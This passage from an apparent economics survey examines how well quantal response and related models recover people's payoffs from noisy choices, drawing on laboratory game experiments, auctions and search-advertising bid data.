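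This makes a large difference in Ochs's game, where Column played Heads 36.6% of the time in those rounds. If Row values money in proportion to its amount, the advantage of Heads over Tails is 21% of the large prize's value. With an exponent of 0.6, it is 9%, so Row's weak response to the large prize looks much less careless. Column can win only one size of prize, so curvature doesn't affect Column's choices.

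The Vienna results weaken this explanation because a more flexible error distribution explained most of what a curved payoff function had seemed to explain. The games and participants were different, so the 2003 estimate may still be right for the people it describes. But a weak response to a large prize could come from diminishing returns to money or from the shape of the errors, and the two explanations imply different preferences. Someone with an exponent of 0.6 would prefer a sure half of the prize to a 60% chance of all of it, while someone who values money in proportion to its amount would take the gamble.

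### Why a crowd of logit players doesn't look logit

The unusual error shape in Vienna may come from pooling people who differ in precision. In the earlier example, half the group has a precision of 0.5 and the other half has a precision of 4. The table compares this group's errors with those of a single logit player whose errors have the same variance. An error here is the absolute difference between the random terms on two actions.

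| Size of error | Mixed group | Single logit player |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 44% | 17% |
| 0.5 to 6 | 51% | 80% |
| Above 6 | 5% | 3% |

The precise members make the small errors and the imprecise members make the very large ones. This is the same pattern as in Vienna, so the estimated curve may not describe any individual student. But differences in precision can't be the whole explanation. Hoelzemann and colleagues tested students one at a time, allowing each their own precision and payoff function, and logit errors still led to more rejections than flexible errors did.

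Golman (2011) showed in *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents* that, under mild technical conditions, a single representative player can always reproduce the average choice frequencies of a group of heterogeneous players. But in games with four or more actions, this player's errors can't be independent and identically distributed across actions, even if every real player's errors are. This is because someone drawn at random from the group may be an imprecise person, whose errors all tend to be large. A large error on one action therefore makes large errors on the others more likely.

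Responsiveness and monotonicity, two of the conditions for regular QRE, carry over from individuals to the group, so Golman recommends analysing pooled data with regular QRE.

Golman also cites a companion result that an analyst who fits one precision to a mixed group will underestimate it on average, making people look less rational than they are. If the analyst sets the precision from a known payoff, the inferred values of other outcomes can also be wrong, because the fitted precision depends on the size of the payoff gap.

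### Does precision stay fixed when the stakes change?

An observer who applies the precision λ from one game to another relies on the invariance assumption. Under logit QRE with a fixed λ, doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. In Ochs's game, if λ is 1, doubling the payoffs should reduce Column's frequency of Heads from 45% to 37%.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested this kind of prediction in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000). They varied the size of the payoffs in lopsided two-by-two games while keeping the Nash equilibrium the same. They found little evidence of the predicted effects of payoff size. A version of QRE in which players differ in precision fitted the data significantly better.

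These two findings may be connected, because a mixed group can appear to become less precise as the stakes rise even if nobody in it changes. In the group with precisions of 0.5 and 4, an analyst would see the following:

| Payoff gap between two actions | Group picks the better action | Precision that fits this choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% | 1.40 |
| 2 | 86.5% | 0.93 |
| 4 | 94.0% | 0.69 |

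The precise members almost always choose correctly even when the gap is 1, so raising the stakes can't improve their choices much. The remaining errors come mostly from the imprecise members. An analyst who measured a precision of 1.40 at the smallest gap and assumed it was fixed would infer a gap of 2.0 from the last row, half the true size.

Individuals may also change how careful they are. In *Endogenous quantal response equilibrium*, Friedman (2020) models players who choose their own precision at a cost. Such players have a reason to concentrate harder when more money is at stake, which would make play respond more strongly to the stakes than a fixed λ predicts. This could partly offset the effect of pooling, and an observer who saw only the total response couldn't tell how large either effect was.

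Hoelzemann and colleagues estimate a logit precision of 7.5 in Vienna, close to the 6.67 they report for the 2003 study of matching pennies. The similarity seems to favour a stable precision, but both figures use a scale that sets the lowest prize to 0 and the highest to 1, whatever the amounts of money. If the stakes in the two experiments differed, similar precisions on this scale would mean different precisions per euro. People might be responding to the size of a prize relative to the others on offer, in which case their choices would reveal little about how much they cared about the money itself.

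### Cyclic monotonicity

When the logit formula fails, some other error distribution might still work. In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum use a condition called cyclic monotonicity to test all error distributions at once, provided that the distribution stays the same from game to game.

The condition follows from another way of describing a player with random errors. Such a player behaves as if choosing a whole set of frequencies p to maximise expected payoff minus a cost C(p), where C depends only on the error distribution. (For logit errors, the cost is the negative of entropy divided by λ, so evenly spread choices are cheap and sharply focused ones are expensive.) Let $u^m$ be the list of expected payoffs in game m, and $p^m$ the player's frequencies there. Since $p^{m+1}$ is the best choice in game m + 1, it must do at least as well there as the frequencies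 from game m:

$$u^{m+1}\cdot p^{m+1} - C(p^{m+1}) \;\ge\; u^{m+1}\cdot p^m - C(p^m).$$

Now take a cycle of games that ends where it began, and add up these inequalities. Each cost appears once on both sides, so the costs cancel:

$$\sum_m u^m\cdot p^m \;\ge\; \sum_m u^{m+1}\cdot p^m.$$

In other words, using each game's choice frequencies in the next game in the cycle could not raise the player's total expected payoff. The analyst can check this without knowing the error distribution. With only two actions, the condition requires only that a player not choose an action less often when its relative payoff improves. The invariance assumption is essential because the C terms cancel only if C is the same in every game.

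Melo and colleagues applied the test to 96 students at the University of California, Irvine. The students played up to four card-matching games with three actions: 1, 2 and Joker. Column's payoffs were the same in all four games, and only Row's changed. The following figures combine the published frequencies with the money payoffs for two of the games:

| Row's action | Expected payoff, first game | Frequency, first game | Expected payoff, fourth game | Frequency, fourth game |
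|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 27.3% | 17.8 | 47.3% |
| 2 | 16.5 | 34.9% | 19.7 | 22.0% |
| Joker | 17.3 | 37.8% | 17.3 | 30.7% |

The only change to the rules was that Row's payoff when both players chose 1 rose from 10 to 20. Row players chose action 1 much more often. But in the fourth game, action 1 paid Row the top amount of 30 only when Column chose 2, which Column players rarely did. They often chose 1, which made Row's action 2 pay 30. Action 2's expected payoff therefore rose twice as much as action 1's, yet Row players chose it less often. If they had swapped their choice frequencies between the two games, their total expected payoff would have risen by about 0.09. This violation is small, but no fixed error distribution allows it.

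Across all cycles, the pooled test statistic was 68.2, well above the 5% threshold of 30.0. The entire violation came from Row players. The pooled conclusions stayed the same when Melo and colleagues allowed for risk aversion by repeating the test with many degrees of utility curvature.

When they tested students one at a time, they rejected quantal response for only 29 of the 96 at the 5% level. They attribute the contrast to differences between people, but differences in error distributions alone can't explain it. The inequality is linear in the frequencies, so if every Row player satisfied it with the same expected payoffs, their average frequencies would satisfy it too. The make-up of the group could matter, because only one of the three sessions included all four games, so the pooled frequencies compare partly different people. If that doesn't explain the contrast, some individuals must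 have violated the condition undetected.

The test quite likely missed some violations, because each student made only about 40 choices. Melo and colleagues showed that it was good at detecting violations in simulations with at least 1,000 choices. The students violated 42% of the inequalities on average, while someone who ignored payoffs would violate about half. A student who passed may have been a quantal responder, or may have made too few choices for the test to detect violations.

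### The compromise game

Friedman and Gonçalves found that data from the compromise game, which Juan Carrillo and Thomas Palfrey studied in 2009, violate a different condition. Each player privately learns their strength, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and then chooses to fight or flee. If either player fights, the stronger one gets 1 and the weaker one gets nothing. If both flee, each gets a compromise payoff B.

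A player's choice matters only when the opponent flees. Fleeing then pays B, while fighting pays 1 if the player is stronger and 0 otherwise. A player who cares only about expected money is therefore indifferent if their strength gives them a probability B of being stronger than a fleeing opponent. In any regular QRE, a player with this strength fights half the time.

In the experiment, 56 Princeton students played 20 rounds. Stronger players fought more often, as QRE requires, but the indifferent players were far from evenly split:

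| Compromise payoff B | Strength that makes a player indifferent | How often such players fought | Strength at which players fought half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.230 | 13.4% | 0.416 |
| 0.39 | 0.150 | 9.6% | 0.379 |

Both fighting rates have 99% confidence intervals that end below 20%, so chance can't account for the gap. The original study had already found that logit QRE missed part of the pattern, because very weak players almost never fought and very strong ones almost always did. Friedman and Gonçalves show that replacing the logit curve with another regular one wouldn't solve the problem.

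They suggest that players misjudged their opponents, underestimating how often weak players flee or how often strong players fight. Risk aversion would also make players flee more, but it would have to be severe. A smooth curve through the reported fighting rates implies that a player with a strength of 0.416 beats a little over 80% of fleeing opponents. For this player to be indifferent when B is 0.50, a guaranteed half of the prize would have to be worth over 80% as much to them as the whole prize, compared with 66% under the exponent from the 2003 study.

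A third possibility is that the errors were biased towards fleeing. Regular QRE rules this out, but the model that Hoelzemann and colleagues fitted in Vienna allows it. Wrong beliefs, a strong dislike of risk or a habit of backing down could therefore each explain the same data. Only the dislike of risk would clearly give an assistant reason to keep fleeing on the player's behalf.

### Comparisons with level-k models

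QRE assumes that players know how often their opponents choose each action. Both the card-matching and the compromise games suggest that some players don't. Level-k models drop this assumption, and Wright and Leyton-Brown tested whether doing so improves predictions. Their ten data sets cover games that people played without repetition, so players had little chance to learn what others do. They fitted each model to part of the data and scored it on the rest, so fitting chance patterns didn't improve a model's score.

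Quantal level-k, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed in 1994, predicted play best. It adds logit errors to level-k reasoning. Its five parameters are the shares of level-1 and level-2 players, the precision of each, and the precision that level-2 players attribute to level-1 players, which may be wrong. On the combined data it predicted much better than QRE and the other models, and it was the best or nearly the best on each data set. It also did better than level-k models without logit errors. Limited reasoning and errors that depend on how much payoff they lose therefore seem to be separate features of human play, and anyone who fits a model with only one of them will attribute some effects of the other to the wrong cause.

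Wright and Leyton-Brown analyzed a simpler model, Poisson cognitive hierarchy, in which players respond to a mixture of all the levels below them and never make errors. Earlier researchers had recommended setting the average number of reasoning steps to 1.5, but Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated it to be between 0.51 and 0.59. An average of 0.55 would mean that 58% of people choose completely at random. More plausibly, many of them were thinking but made mistakes, which the model could account for only by adding random players.

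Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2009), in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, show that QRE and cognitive hierarchy are more closely related than they appear. A model in which logit players differ in precision and may underestimate the precision of others includes cognitive hierarchy as a special case. In experiments designed to distinguish these models, they found that people responded noisily to payoffs and differed in precision, and that in some games they underestimated others' precision.

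Friedman (2019), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, collected people's beliefs as well as their choices. A modified cognitive hierarchy model with risk aversion jointly fit both well. The estimates also suggest that players reasoned more deeply in the role with more lopsided payoffs. If so, changing a player's payoffs to learn what they want may also change how they think about their opponent, and their choices would reflect both changes.

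The choice of model therefore matters for inferring payoffs, but predictive accuracy alone is not enough to choose one. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that the fitted parameters of quantal level-k didn't make sense under the model's own account of how people reason. They built a simpler variant with more plausible parameters, and it predicted even better. Their data sets came with known money payoffs, so they only had to model the reasoning and the errors. If an observer also had to estimate the payoffs, mistakes in the model would be harder to detect, because wrong payoff estimates could compensate for them.

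## Laboratory tests that hide a known payoff and try to recover it

In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the money payoffs, so their true values are known. An analyst can hide one payoff, estimate it from how people played, and compare the estimate with the true value. This test measures the error in the inferred payoff itself, using play that contains real people's mistakes.

The answer key is in points or money, however, so a method that correctly inferred a player's enjoyment of winning would seem to fail.

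### Selten and Chmura's twelve games

Most of this evidence comes from one large data set. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, had 864 students at the University of Bonn play twelve games with two actions per player. The students formed 108 separate groups of eight, and each group played a single game for 200 rounds. Four members always played as Row and four as Column, with new pairings every round. After each round, players learned their opponent's action. The students earned about €24 on average.

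Six of the games are constant-sum, so whatever one player gains the other loses. Selten and Chmura wanted such games because people in a pilot experiment had often reported trying to cooperate. The other six games allow some cooperation.

Row's payoffs in Game 1 are as follows, with one of them hidden:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | x | 0 |
| Row plays Down | 9 | 10 |

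Across the twelve groups that played this game, Row chose Up 7.9% of the time and Column chose Left 69.0%. The task is to work out x.

### Solving for the hidden payoff

The formula from *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* that estimated Row's large prize in the pennies game also works here. It needs only one extra term, for the 9 that Row gets from Down against Left. If p is the frequency of Up and q the frequency of Left, the estimate is

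$$\hat x = 9+\frac{10(1-q)}{q}+\frac{1}{\lambda q}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first two terms add up to 13.49. This is the Nash estimate, the value of x that would make Row indifferent between Up and Down. The last term corrects it for noise. Row rarely chose Up, so the log odds are negative (−2.456) and the correction lowers the estimate:

$$\hat x = 13.49-\frac{3.56}{\lambda}.$$

The answer therefore depends heavily on λ:

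| Precision λ | Estimate of x |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4 |
| 1.05 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 11.7 |
| 8.84 | 13.1 |
| Infinite (Nash) | 13.5 |

The true value is 10, and the estimate at λ = 1.05 is almost exactly right. At λ = 0.5 the estimate falls below 9, which would make Up worse than Down whatever Column did, so an observer who believed it would treat every choice of Up as a mistake. At λ = 1.05, the same choices suggest that the player is right to choose Up when Column is likely enough to play Left.

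The table includes 8.84 because Selten and Chmura originally reported it as the best fit to their data. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in a comment also called *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, found computational errors in the article, and Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections in a reply with the same title. The corrected value is 1.05. Anyone who had used the original value to infer payoffs would have got an estimate close to the Nash estimate, three points too high in this game.

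### Six methods compared

*From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* repeats this exercise for all eight payoffs in every game, hiding one at a time and using the average play of each of the 108 groups. It compares the logit method and the Nash method with four others. Three of these assume that play has settled into an equilibrium:

- **Action sampling:** players remember a few of their opponents' past moves and choose the best response to that sample. The best-fitting sample size is 12.
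- **Payoff sampling:** players remember a few payoffs from each of their own actions (six is the best-fitting number) and choose the action with the higher total.
- **Impulse balance:** after each round, players feel drawn towards the other action if it would have paid more. Losses count double, and in equilibrium the pulls in the two directions balance.

Quantal regret, the remaining method, needs a longer explanation below.

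Action sampling has no λ because its noise comes from unrepresentative samples. In Game 1, Row should choose Up only if the share of Lefts in the sample exceeds 10/(x + 1). When Column plays Left 69% of the time, a sample of 12 contains at least 11 Lefts about 7.5% of the time, close to the 7.9% of rounds in which Row chose Up. Row therefore seems to need at least 11 Lefts to choose Up, which puts x between 9.9 and 11. The method takes the midpoint, about 10.5.

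The payoffs in the twelve games run from 0 to 22, and the analyst restricts every estimate to this range. The root mean squared error in the table is a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses:

| Method | Root mean squared error | Average error | Estimates within 3 of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81.1% |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85.4% |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85.0% |
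| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82.1% |
| Logit QRE | 2.82 | 2.25 | 82.5% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 2.99 | 68.9% |

Every method that allows for imperfect play did significantly better than Nash. Using logit QRE instead of Nash reduced the average error by a quarter. Among the methods that allow for imperfect play, quantal regret had the lowest root mean squared error, but its advantage was statistically significant only over impulse balance. The difference between logit QRE and the two sampling methods was not significant either.

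These results support taking people's mistakes into account, but not the logit formula in particular, because two models in which people make mistakes for quite different reasons recovered the payoffs at least as well. Brunner and colleagues found a similar pattern in prediction: after they corrected errors in an earlier analysis, Nash fitted the frequencies worst and the other four equilibrium models did about equally well.

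The four behavioural equilibrium methods were often close to the truth but occasionally far off. Game 1 shows how this can happen with the logit method. In this constant-sum game, Column gains 1 by playing Left instead of Right against Down, and loses 10 by doing so against Up. If we hide Column's payoff from Up and Left, the logit estimate with λ = 1.05 is 8 points too high, while the Nash estimate is 1.7 points too low. Column chose Left 69% of the time, so under the logit model Left should be worth 0.76 more than Right on average. But Row chose Up only 7.9% of the time, so the hidden payoff has to change a great deal to affect that average. A payoff from a situation that rarely arises has little influence on choices, so any flaw in the noise model is magnified in the estimate.

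### Quantal regret

In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, Nisan and Noti (2017) proposed a method that doesn't assume equilibrium. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned per round, on average, by sticking to the best single action throughout. The analyst can calculate what the player's regret would have been under any candidate value of the hidden payoff.

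An earlier method, which Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos developed for advertising auctions, picks the candidate with the least regret. In a game with two actions each, this is the same as the Nash estimate unless the analyst considers only whole numbers. Nisan and Noti instead take a weighted average of all the candidates, giving less weight to those that imply more regret:

$$\hat x=\frac{\sum_x x\,e^{-\lambda\,\text{regret}(x)}}{\sum_x e^{-\lambda\,\text{regret}(x)}}.$$

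This λ measures how strongly people avoid regret and is a different quantity from the precision in a logit response.

Nisan and Noti illustrate the method with one group that played Game 1. Row chose Up in 11% of rounds (7% with Column choosing Left and 4% with Right) and Down in 89% (61% with Left and 28% with Right). Regret is lowest at x = 13.7. If x were 10, Row would have lost 0.33 a round by sometimes choosing Up. If x were 17, Row would have lost 2.08 a round by not always choosing Up. Both values are more than 3 points from the minimum, but 17 implies a much larger loss. With λ = 3, the weighted average of x is 10.2.

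The analyst needs a value for λ here too. Nisan and Noti offer a rule of thumb that requires no fitting, which is to set λ to the inverse of about 3% of a typical payoff in the game. The method did better than Nash over a wide range of λ values. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* also estimated λ for each game from the other eleven, which gave an average of 2.64 and left the conclusions unchanged.

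The method's statistical basis is weaker than its results. Nisan and Noti can justify the formula by assuming that a sequence of choices becomes exponentially less likely as its regret rises, and that a normalising constant doesn't depend on the hidden payoff. They acknowledge that this isn't a realistic model of the world. Regret is averaged per round, so more rounds with the same frequencies of play don't narrow the weights, and the estimate need not approach the truth as data accumulate.

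Suppose people played Game 1 exactly as Nash equilibrium predicts, choosing Up 9.1% of the time and Left 90.9% of the time. The Nash method would recover x = 10. Quantal regret with λ = 3, averaging over whole numbers from 0 to 22, would give 7.3 even after a million rounds, and the logit method with λ = 1.05 would give 7.6. Both methods lower the estimate to allow for errors that these players don't make. They worked well in Bonn because the students departed from Nash play by roughly the amount the methods correct for.

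Nisan and Noti also estimated payoffs from each student's own 200 choices, which is closer to inferring what one person wants. The root mean squared error of quantal regret rose from 2.29 for groups to 2.95 for individuals, and the share of estimates within 3 points fell from 82% to 73%. The Nash method's error rose from 3.41 to 4.72. Combining all the groups that played the same game reduced the quantal-regret error to 2.01, but the Nash error was still 3.12, so most of the Nash method's error for groups did not come from sampling noise.

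In the constant-sum games, quantal regret was less accurate than the method that minimises regret when the analyst combined evidence from both players, using the fact that their payoffs add up to a known total. Quantal regret had an error of 1.94, compared with 1.66 for the method that minimises regret.

### What the analyst already knew

The logit method received seven of the eight payoffs in each game and uses Row's other three to estimate x. The payoff of 9 from Down against Left matters most, because Row's play depends only on the payoff gaps within each column, and the method estimates x relative to that 9. If the analyst had wrongly believed it to be 12, the estimate of x would also have been 3 points higher, and Row's play could not have revealed the mistake.

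The precision of 1.05 was also the best fit to these same twelve games with every payoff known, including the ones hidden in the test. Because the same value was used for all the games, leaving out any one of them would probably have changed it little. The more serious limitation is that the analyst needed data from similar people in similar games with known payoffs, and nobody has such data for most of what people want.

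The comparison therefore didn't test whether an analyst could recover payoffs and noise together. For Game 1, both can be roughly estimated from the published frequencies. If Row and Column are equally precise, the analyst can estimate λ from Column, whose payoffs are all known, and apply it to Row. Against Row's actual play, Left was worth only 0.131 more to Column than Right, yet Column chose it 69% of the time. This implies a λ of 6.1 and an estimate of 12.9 for x, which is not much better than the Nash estimate.

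In the one group Nisan and Noti use as an example, the attempt to recover the payoff fails completely. Row chose Up slightly more often, which made Right the better action for Column by 0.21. Column still chose Left 68% of the time, which the model can fit only with a negative precision.

Another approach is to observe Row against a different Column. Selten and Chmura made this possible by pairing each constant-sum game with another game that has the same payoff gaps between actions. In Game 7, the partner of Game 1, Column played Left only 56.4% of the time. This made Up a worse choice than in Game 1, but Row chose it more often, 14.1% of the time. Solving the two logit equations together gives a prize of 46 and a precision of −0.11.

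This is a harsh test, because different students played the two games and logit QRE predicts no difference in play between them. Something outside the model, perhaps attempts to cooperate, must have changed the frequencies. Still, Row's choices moved in the direction quantal response requires in only two of the six pairs, although the changes were tiny in two of the other four. The logit method gives useful estimates from these data when λ is supplied from outside, but can give absurd ones otherwise.

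### Bidders with assigned values

Nisan and Noti also tested quantal regret on an advertising auction they had run in the laboratory with Ilan Yaniv. Groups of five people bid for five advertising positions in 1,500 auctions, one per second. Each of the 120 bidders had a private value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, and the analyst had to infer this value from the bids.

Half the groups used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which bidding one's true value is always optimal. The other half used the generalised second-price rule, which search engines commonly used and which gives bidders a reason to bid below their value. The last row of the table is a benchmark calculated by ignoring the bids and guessing 33 for everyone, assuming the five values were equally common.

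| Method | Error, VCG | Within 6 coins, VCG | Error, second-price | Within 6 coins, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium methods | 6.46 | 61.7% | 9.73 and 9.87 | 48.3% and 41.7% |
| Least regret | 6.26 | 63.3% | 8.02 | 56.7% |
| Quantal regret | 4.22 | 81.7% | 5.09 | 81.7% |
| Always guessing 33 | 8.49 | 60.0% | 8.49 | 60.0% |

Under the second-price rule, both equilibrium methods did worse than the constant guess. Under the VCG rule, the equilibrium method takes a person's average bid as their value, but even there its estimates fell within 6 coins of the true value for hardly more people than the constant guess did.

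Quantal regret had an advantage in this test because it averages over candidate values from 1 to 60, and the middle of this range, 30.5, happens to be close to the average true value. When the bids give little information, the estimate therefore moves towards 30.5, which is a good guess. This can't explain the whole result, since the method's errors were far below those of the constant guess. Like the other methods, it tended to overestimate the lowest values and underestimate the highest.

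People's payoffs were also easier to recover after practice. When Nisan and Noti used only the second half of the auctions, the quantal regret estimates were within 6 coins of the true value for 88% of bidders under the VCG rule and 92% under the second-price rule.

### First-price auctions

The tests in two-action games took the noise level as given, but Bajari and Hortacsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, tried to estimate it together with the payoffs. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 18 MBA students at the University of Houston bid for an item in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The experimenters assigned each student a new value for the item in every auction, drawn uniformly from $0 to $30. Each student submitted one bid to be used if there were three bidders and another if there were six.

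A bidder who bids more is more likely to win but keeps less of the value. If bidders don't mind risk and play the equilibrium, the analyst can reverse this trade-off to get the value v behind a bid b:

$$v=b+\frac{G(b)}{(N-1)\,g(b)}.$$

Here N is the number of bidders, G(b) is the share of bids below b, and g(b) is the density of bids at b. With three bidders and evenly spread values, people should bid two thirds of their value. The formula then multiplies each bid by 1.5 to recover the value.

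The students bid too much for the formula to recover their values. Suppose everyone bids 80% of their value, so someone who values the item at $30 bids $24. The formula multiplies that bid by 1.5 and returns $36. The analyst could instead assume that bidders are averse to risk and value a gain of x dollars at √x. With three such bidders, the equilibrium bid is 80% of value, so the corrected formula multiplies bids by 1.25 and returns $30. The same bids can therefore come from risk-neutral people who value the item more or from risk-averse people who value it less.

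Bajari and Hortacsu compared several models, including one in which bidders learn their chances of winning from earlier bids. They also allowed for the possibility that risk-neutral bidders differ from one another. The table gives the mean absolute error in the estimated distribution of values, so lower is better:

| Model | Three bidders | Six bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, identical bidders | 0.107 | 0.039 |
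| Risk-neutral, differing bidders | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Risk-averse | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Learning | 0.132 | 0.050 |
| Logit QRE | 0.118 | 0.105 |

Logit QRE did worst with six bidders and second worst with three. In this model, a bidder with value v chooses bid b with probability proportional to exp(λ(v − b)Q(b)), where Q(b) is the chance of winning. Bids from auctions with the same number of bidders can't determine both λ and the values, because perfectly precise bidders with suitable values would explain the bids equally well. Bajari and Hortacsu therefore assumed that the values were evenly spread between two unknown limits, which were the same for three and six bidders.

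Even with this help, the estimated limits were $2.31 and $38.12 for three bidders and $8.44 and $31.21 for six. The true limits were $0 and $30 in both cases. The estimates of λ were 6.21 and 4.96, which can't be checked against true values because no experimenter can assign a person's precision.

Bajari and Hortacsu attribute the failure to the logit model's assumption that people make larger errors when those errors lose them less money. With six bidders, a low bid almost never wins, so a person with a value of $1 has almost the same expected payoff from any low bid, including many above $1. The logit formula makes these bids about equally likely, so a given bid is compatible with a wide range of values. The students didn't behave this way. None of them bid more than their value, and they stayed closer to equilibrium with six bidders than with three, although less money was at stake.

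Other researchers had reported that QRE with risk aversion explains bids in such auctions well, but Bajari and Hortacsu found that it fit extremely poorly in their study. To explain the difference, they point out that the earlier researchers knew the bidders' values and had to estimate only the precision and risk aversion, whereas Bajari and Hortacsu also had to infer the values.

The risk-averse model's strong performance also depended on outside information. Its figures in the table come from setting risk aversion to 0.5, the square-root case above, a value suggested by earlier experiments. When Bajari and Hortaçsu tried to estimate each student's risk aversion from bids alone, many of the results made no sense, and some implied that students were bidding more than the item was worth to them. For this reason they preferred the model with differing risk-neutral bidders. In the published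 article of the same title, Bajari and Hortaçsu (2005) instead conclude that the risk-aversion model gives reasonable estimates.

The change matters for inferring what the bidders were like, because the two models attribute high bids to different preferences. Neither explanation is entirely convincing. When Bajari and Hortacsu used the assigned values to measure risk aversion directly, most students seemed less averse to risk with six bidders than with three, which a fixed attitude to risk of this form can't explain. In the model with differing bidders, one student bid as if every item were worth 23% more than its assigned value. Bajari and Hortacsu suggest that some people may get a thrill from winning, or may be inattentive or less skilled at bidding. If this student did get a thrill from winning, the model's estimate may be closer to the student's true payoffs than the assigned values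 are.

### Predicting behaviour under new rules

Researchers can also test an inferred payoff by using it to predict what people will do when the rules change. Salz and Vespa (2020), in *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, did this with a game in which participants act as firms that enter and leave a market. They estimated the game's parameters from play under one set of rules and used them to predict play under another. They then ran the second version in the laboratory and compared the results with the predictions.

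The researchers estimated payoffs by assuming that players respond only to the current state of the market, such as which firms are active. Firms that collude also respond to the past, for example by punishing a rival who broke an understanding. An analyst who ignores collusion could misread the payoffs and make poor predictions. Salz and Vespa found that the resulting errors were modest in most cases.

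Salz and Vespa also found inertia, a tendency to stick with the previous choice. This was a less dramatic departure from equilibrium but did more damage, and they report that it can lead to large prediction errors. This could happen because a firm that stays in the market out of habit looks like one that would lose a lot by leaving. An analyst who attributed its behaviour to a high cost of re-entry would expect a subsidy for new entrants to change that behaviour, but the subsidy would not change the habit.

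## Field data: advertising auctions, firms and drivers

Outside the laboratory, no experimenter sets the value of a click to an advertiser or a minute to a driver. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* points out that this leaves no true value to compare an estimate with. Analysts can still check whether the inferred payoffs predict later choices, whether they are plausible, and whether different methods give similar estimates.

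A model can predict well with the wrong payoffs. Suppose an advertiser chooses between a high bid and a low bid every hour. The high bid brings 50 more clicks and costs $40 more, so if a click is worth v dollars, the high bid is worth 50v − 40 more than the low one. The advertiser bids high 73% of the time, which gives log odds of 1. At least two explanations fit:

| Value per click | Precision λ | High bids now | High bids if the extra clicks cost $60 |
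|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 0.1 | 73% | 27% |
| $1.80 | 0.02 | 73% | 65% |

An analyst could not tell the two explanations apart using years of data at the old price, but could do so if the price varied. The analyst knows the cost in dollars, and an extra dollar lowers the log odds by 0.1 under the first explanation and by 0.02 under the second. Successful prediction is therefore good evidence about payoffs only when conditions have changed in a way that would make the wrong payoffs predict badly.

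### Advertisers' values per click

Search engines auction the advertising spaces beside their results. Each advertiser bids a price per click, and the engine ranks the ads by bid and quality score. For each click, the advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept the ad's position. Advertisers often do best by bidding less than a click is worth to them, so an analyst can't read their values directly from their bids.

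Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, inferred these values without assuming equilibrium. They assumed only that an advertiser does nearly as well as the best fixed bid would have done. Let ΔP(b) be the extra clicks from bidding b throughout, and ΔC(b) the extra cost. A value v fits the data with regret of at most ε if, for every alternative bid b,

$$v\,\Delta P(b) \le \Delta C(b) + \varepsilon.$$

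For example, suppose a higher bid would have brought 100 more clicks for $150 more, and a lower bid would have lost 100 clicks and saved $80. If the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth between $0.80 and $1.50. Allowing a regret of $20 widens the range to between $0.60 and $1.70, and a larger allowance would widen it further. Dropping the equilibrium assumption requires little extra data, though, because the estimated set of values and regrets approaches the true set almost as fast as an earlier equilibrium-based estimate approaches its target.

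Nekipelov and colleagues assigned each ad the single value that implied the least regret relative to what the best fixed bid would have earned. They applied the method to a week of data from nine advertising accounts on Bing. On average, advertisers bid about 60% of their inferred values. For about 30% of the ads in each account, the inferred value implied almost no regret. The relative regret of the rest was spread fairly evenly up to 40%.

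Theory predicts that advertisers bid below their value, so the 60% figure is plausible, but 50% or 80% would have been plausible too. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that advertisers with high regret were still learning. These advertisers might also have wanted something other than clicks, in which case the analyst would be mistaking an unobserved preference for an error.

It is also unclear whether these errors were made by the advertisers or by their bidding software. Nekipelov and colleagues chose accounts that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, because those accounts were more likely to use such software. The inferred value may therefore be the target that someone gave a program. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) models the bidder's learning algorithm directly and infers values from it. An analyst who knew which program a bidder used would have independent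 evidence about the noise model, and such evidence is rarely available for human bidders.

Some uses of these estimates need the value itself. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) used inferred values to calculate whether advertisers would have had less regret by following the platform's recommended bids. If the inferred values are too low, good advice to bid more may look bad.

### Predicting advertisers' bids

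In the laboratory, quantal regret recovered bidders' assigned values more accurately than the least-regret method. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) compared the two methods in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, using two weeks of Bing data covering 13 popular keywords and thousands of bidders. They preferred quantal regret because it implied more reasonable gaps between bids and values and its estimates varied less from day to day.

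Part of that stability may come from the method. Quantal regret averages over candidate values, which here ranged from 1% of a bidder's average bid to six times that bid. If the bids contained no information, the estimate would be about three times the average bid every day, whatever the advertiser's true value. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* describes the field data as further confirmation of quantal regret's advantage, but Noti and Syrgkanis could not measure the accuracy of either method. They also excluded advertisers who were active for fewer than 100 hours or never won the top position. The values of these advertisers are probably among the hardest to infer, since *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* notes that the method did less well for bidders with very low values in experiments.

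Noti and Syrgkanis then used the quantal-regret values to predict bids. In their main model, an advertiser adjusts each bid gradually in the direction that would have raised the payoff in the previous hour:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \eta\, u_t'(b_t).$$

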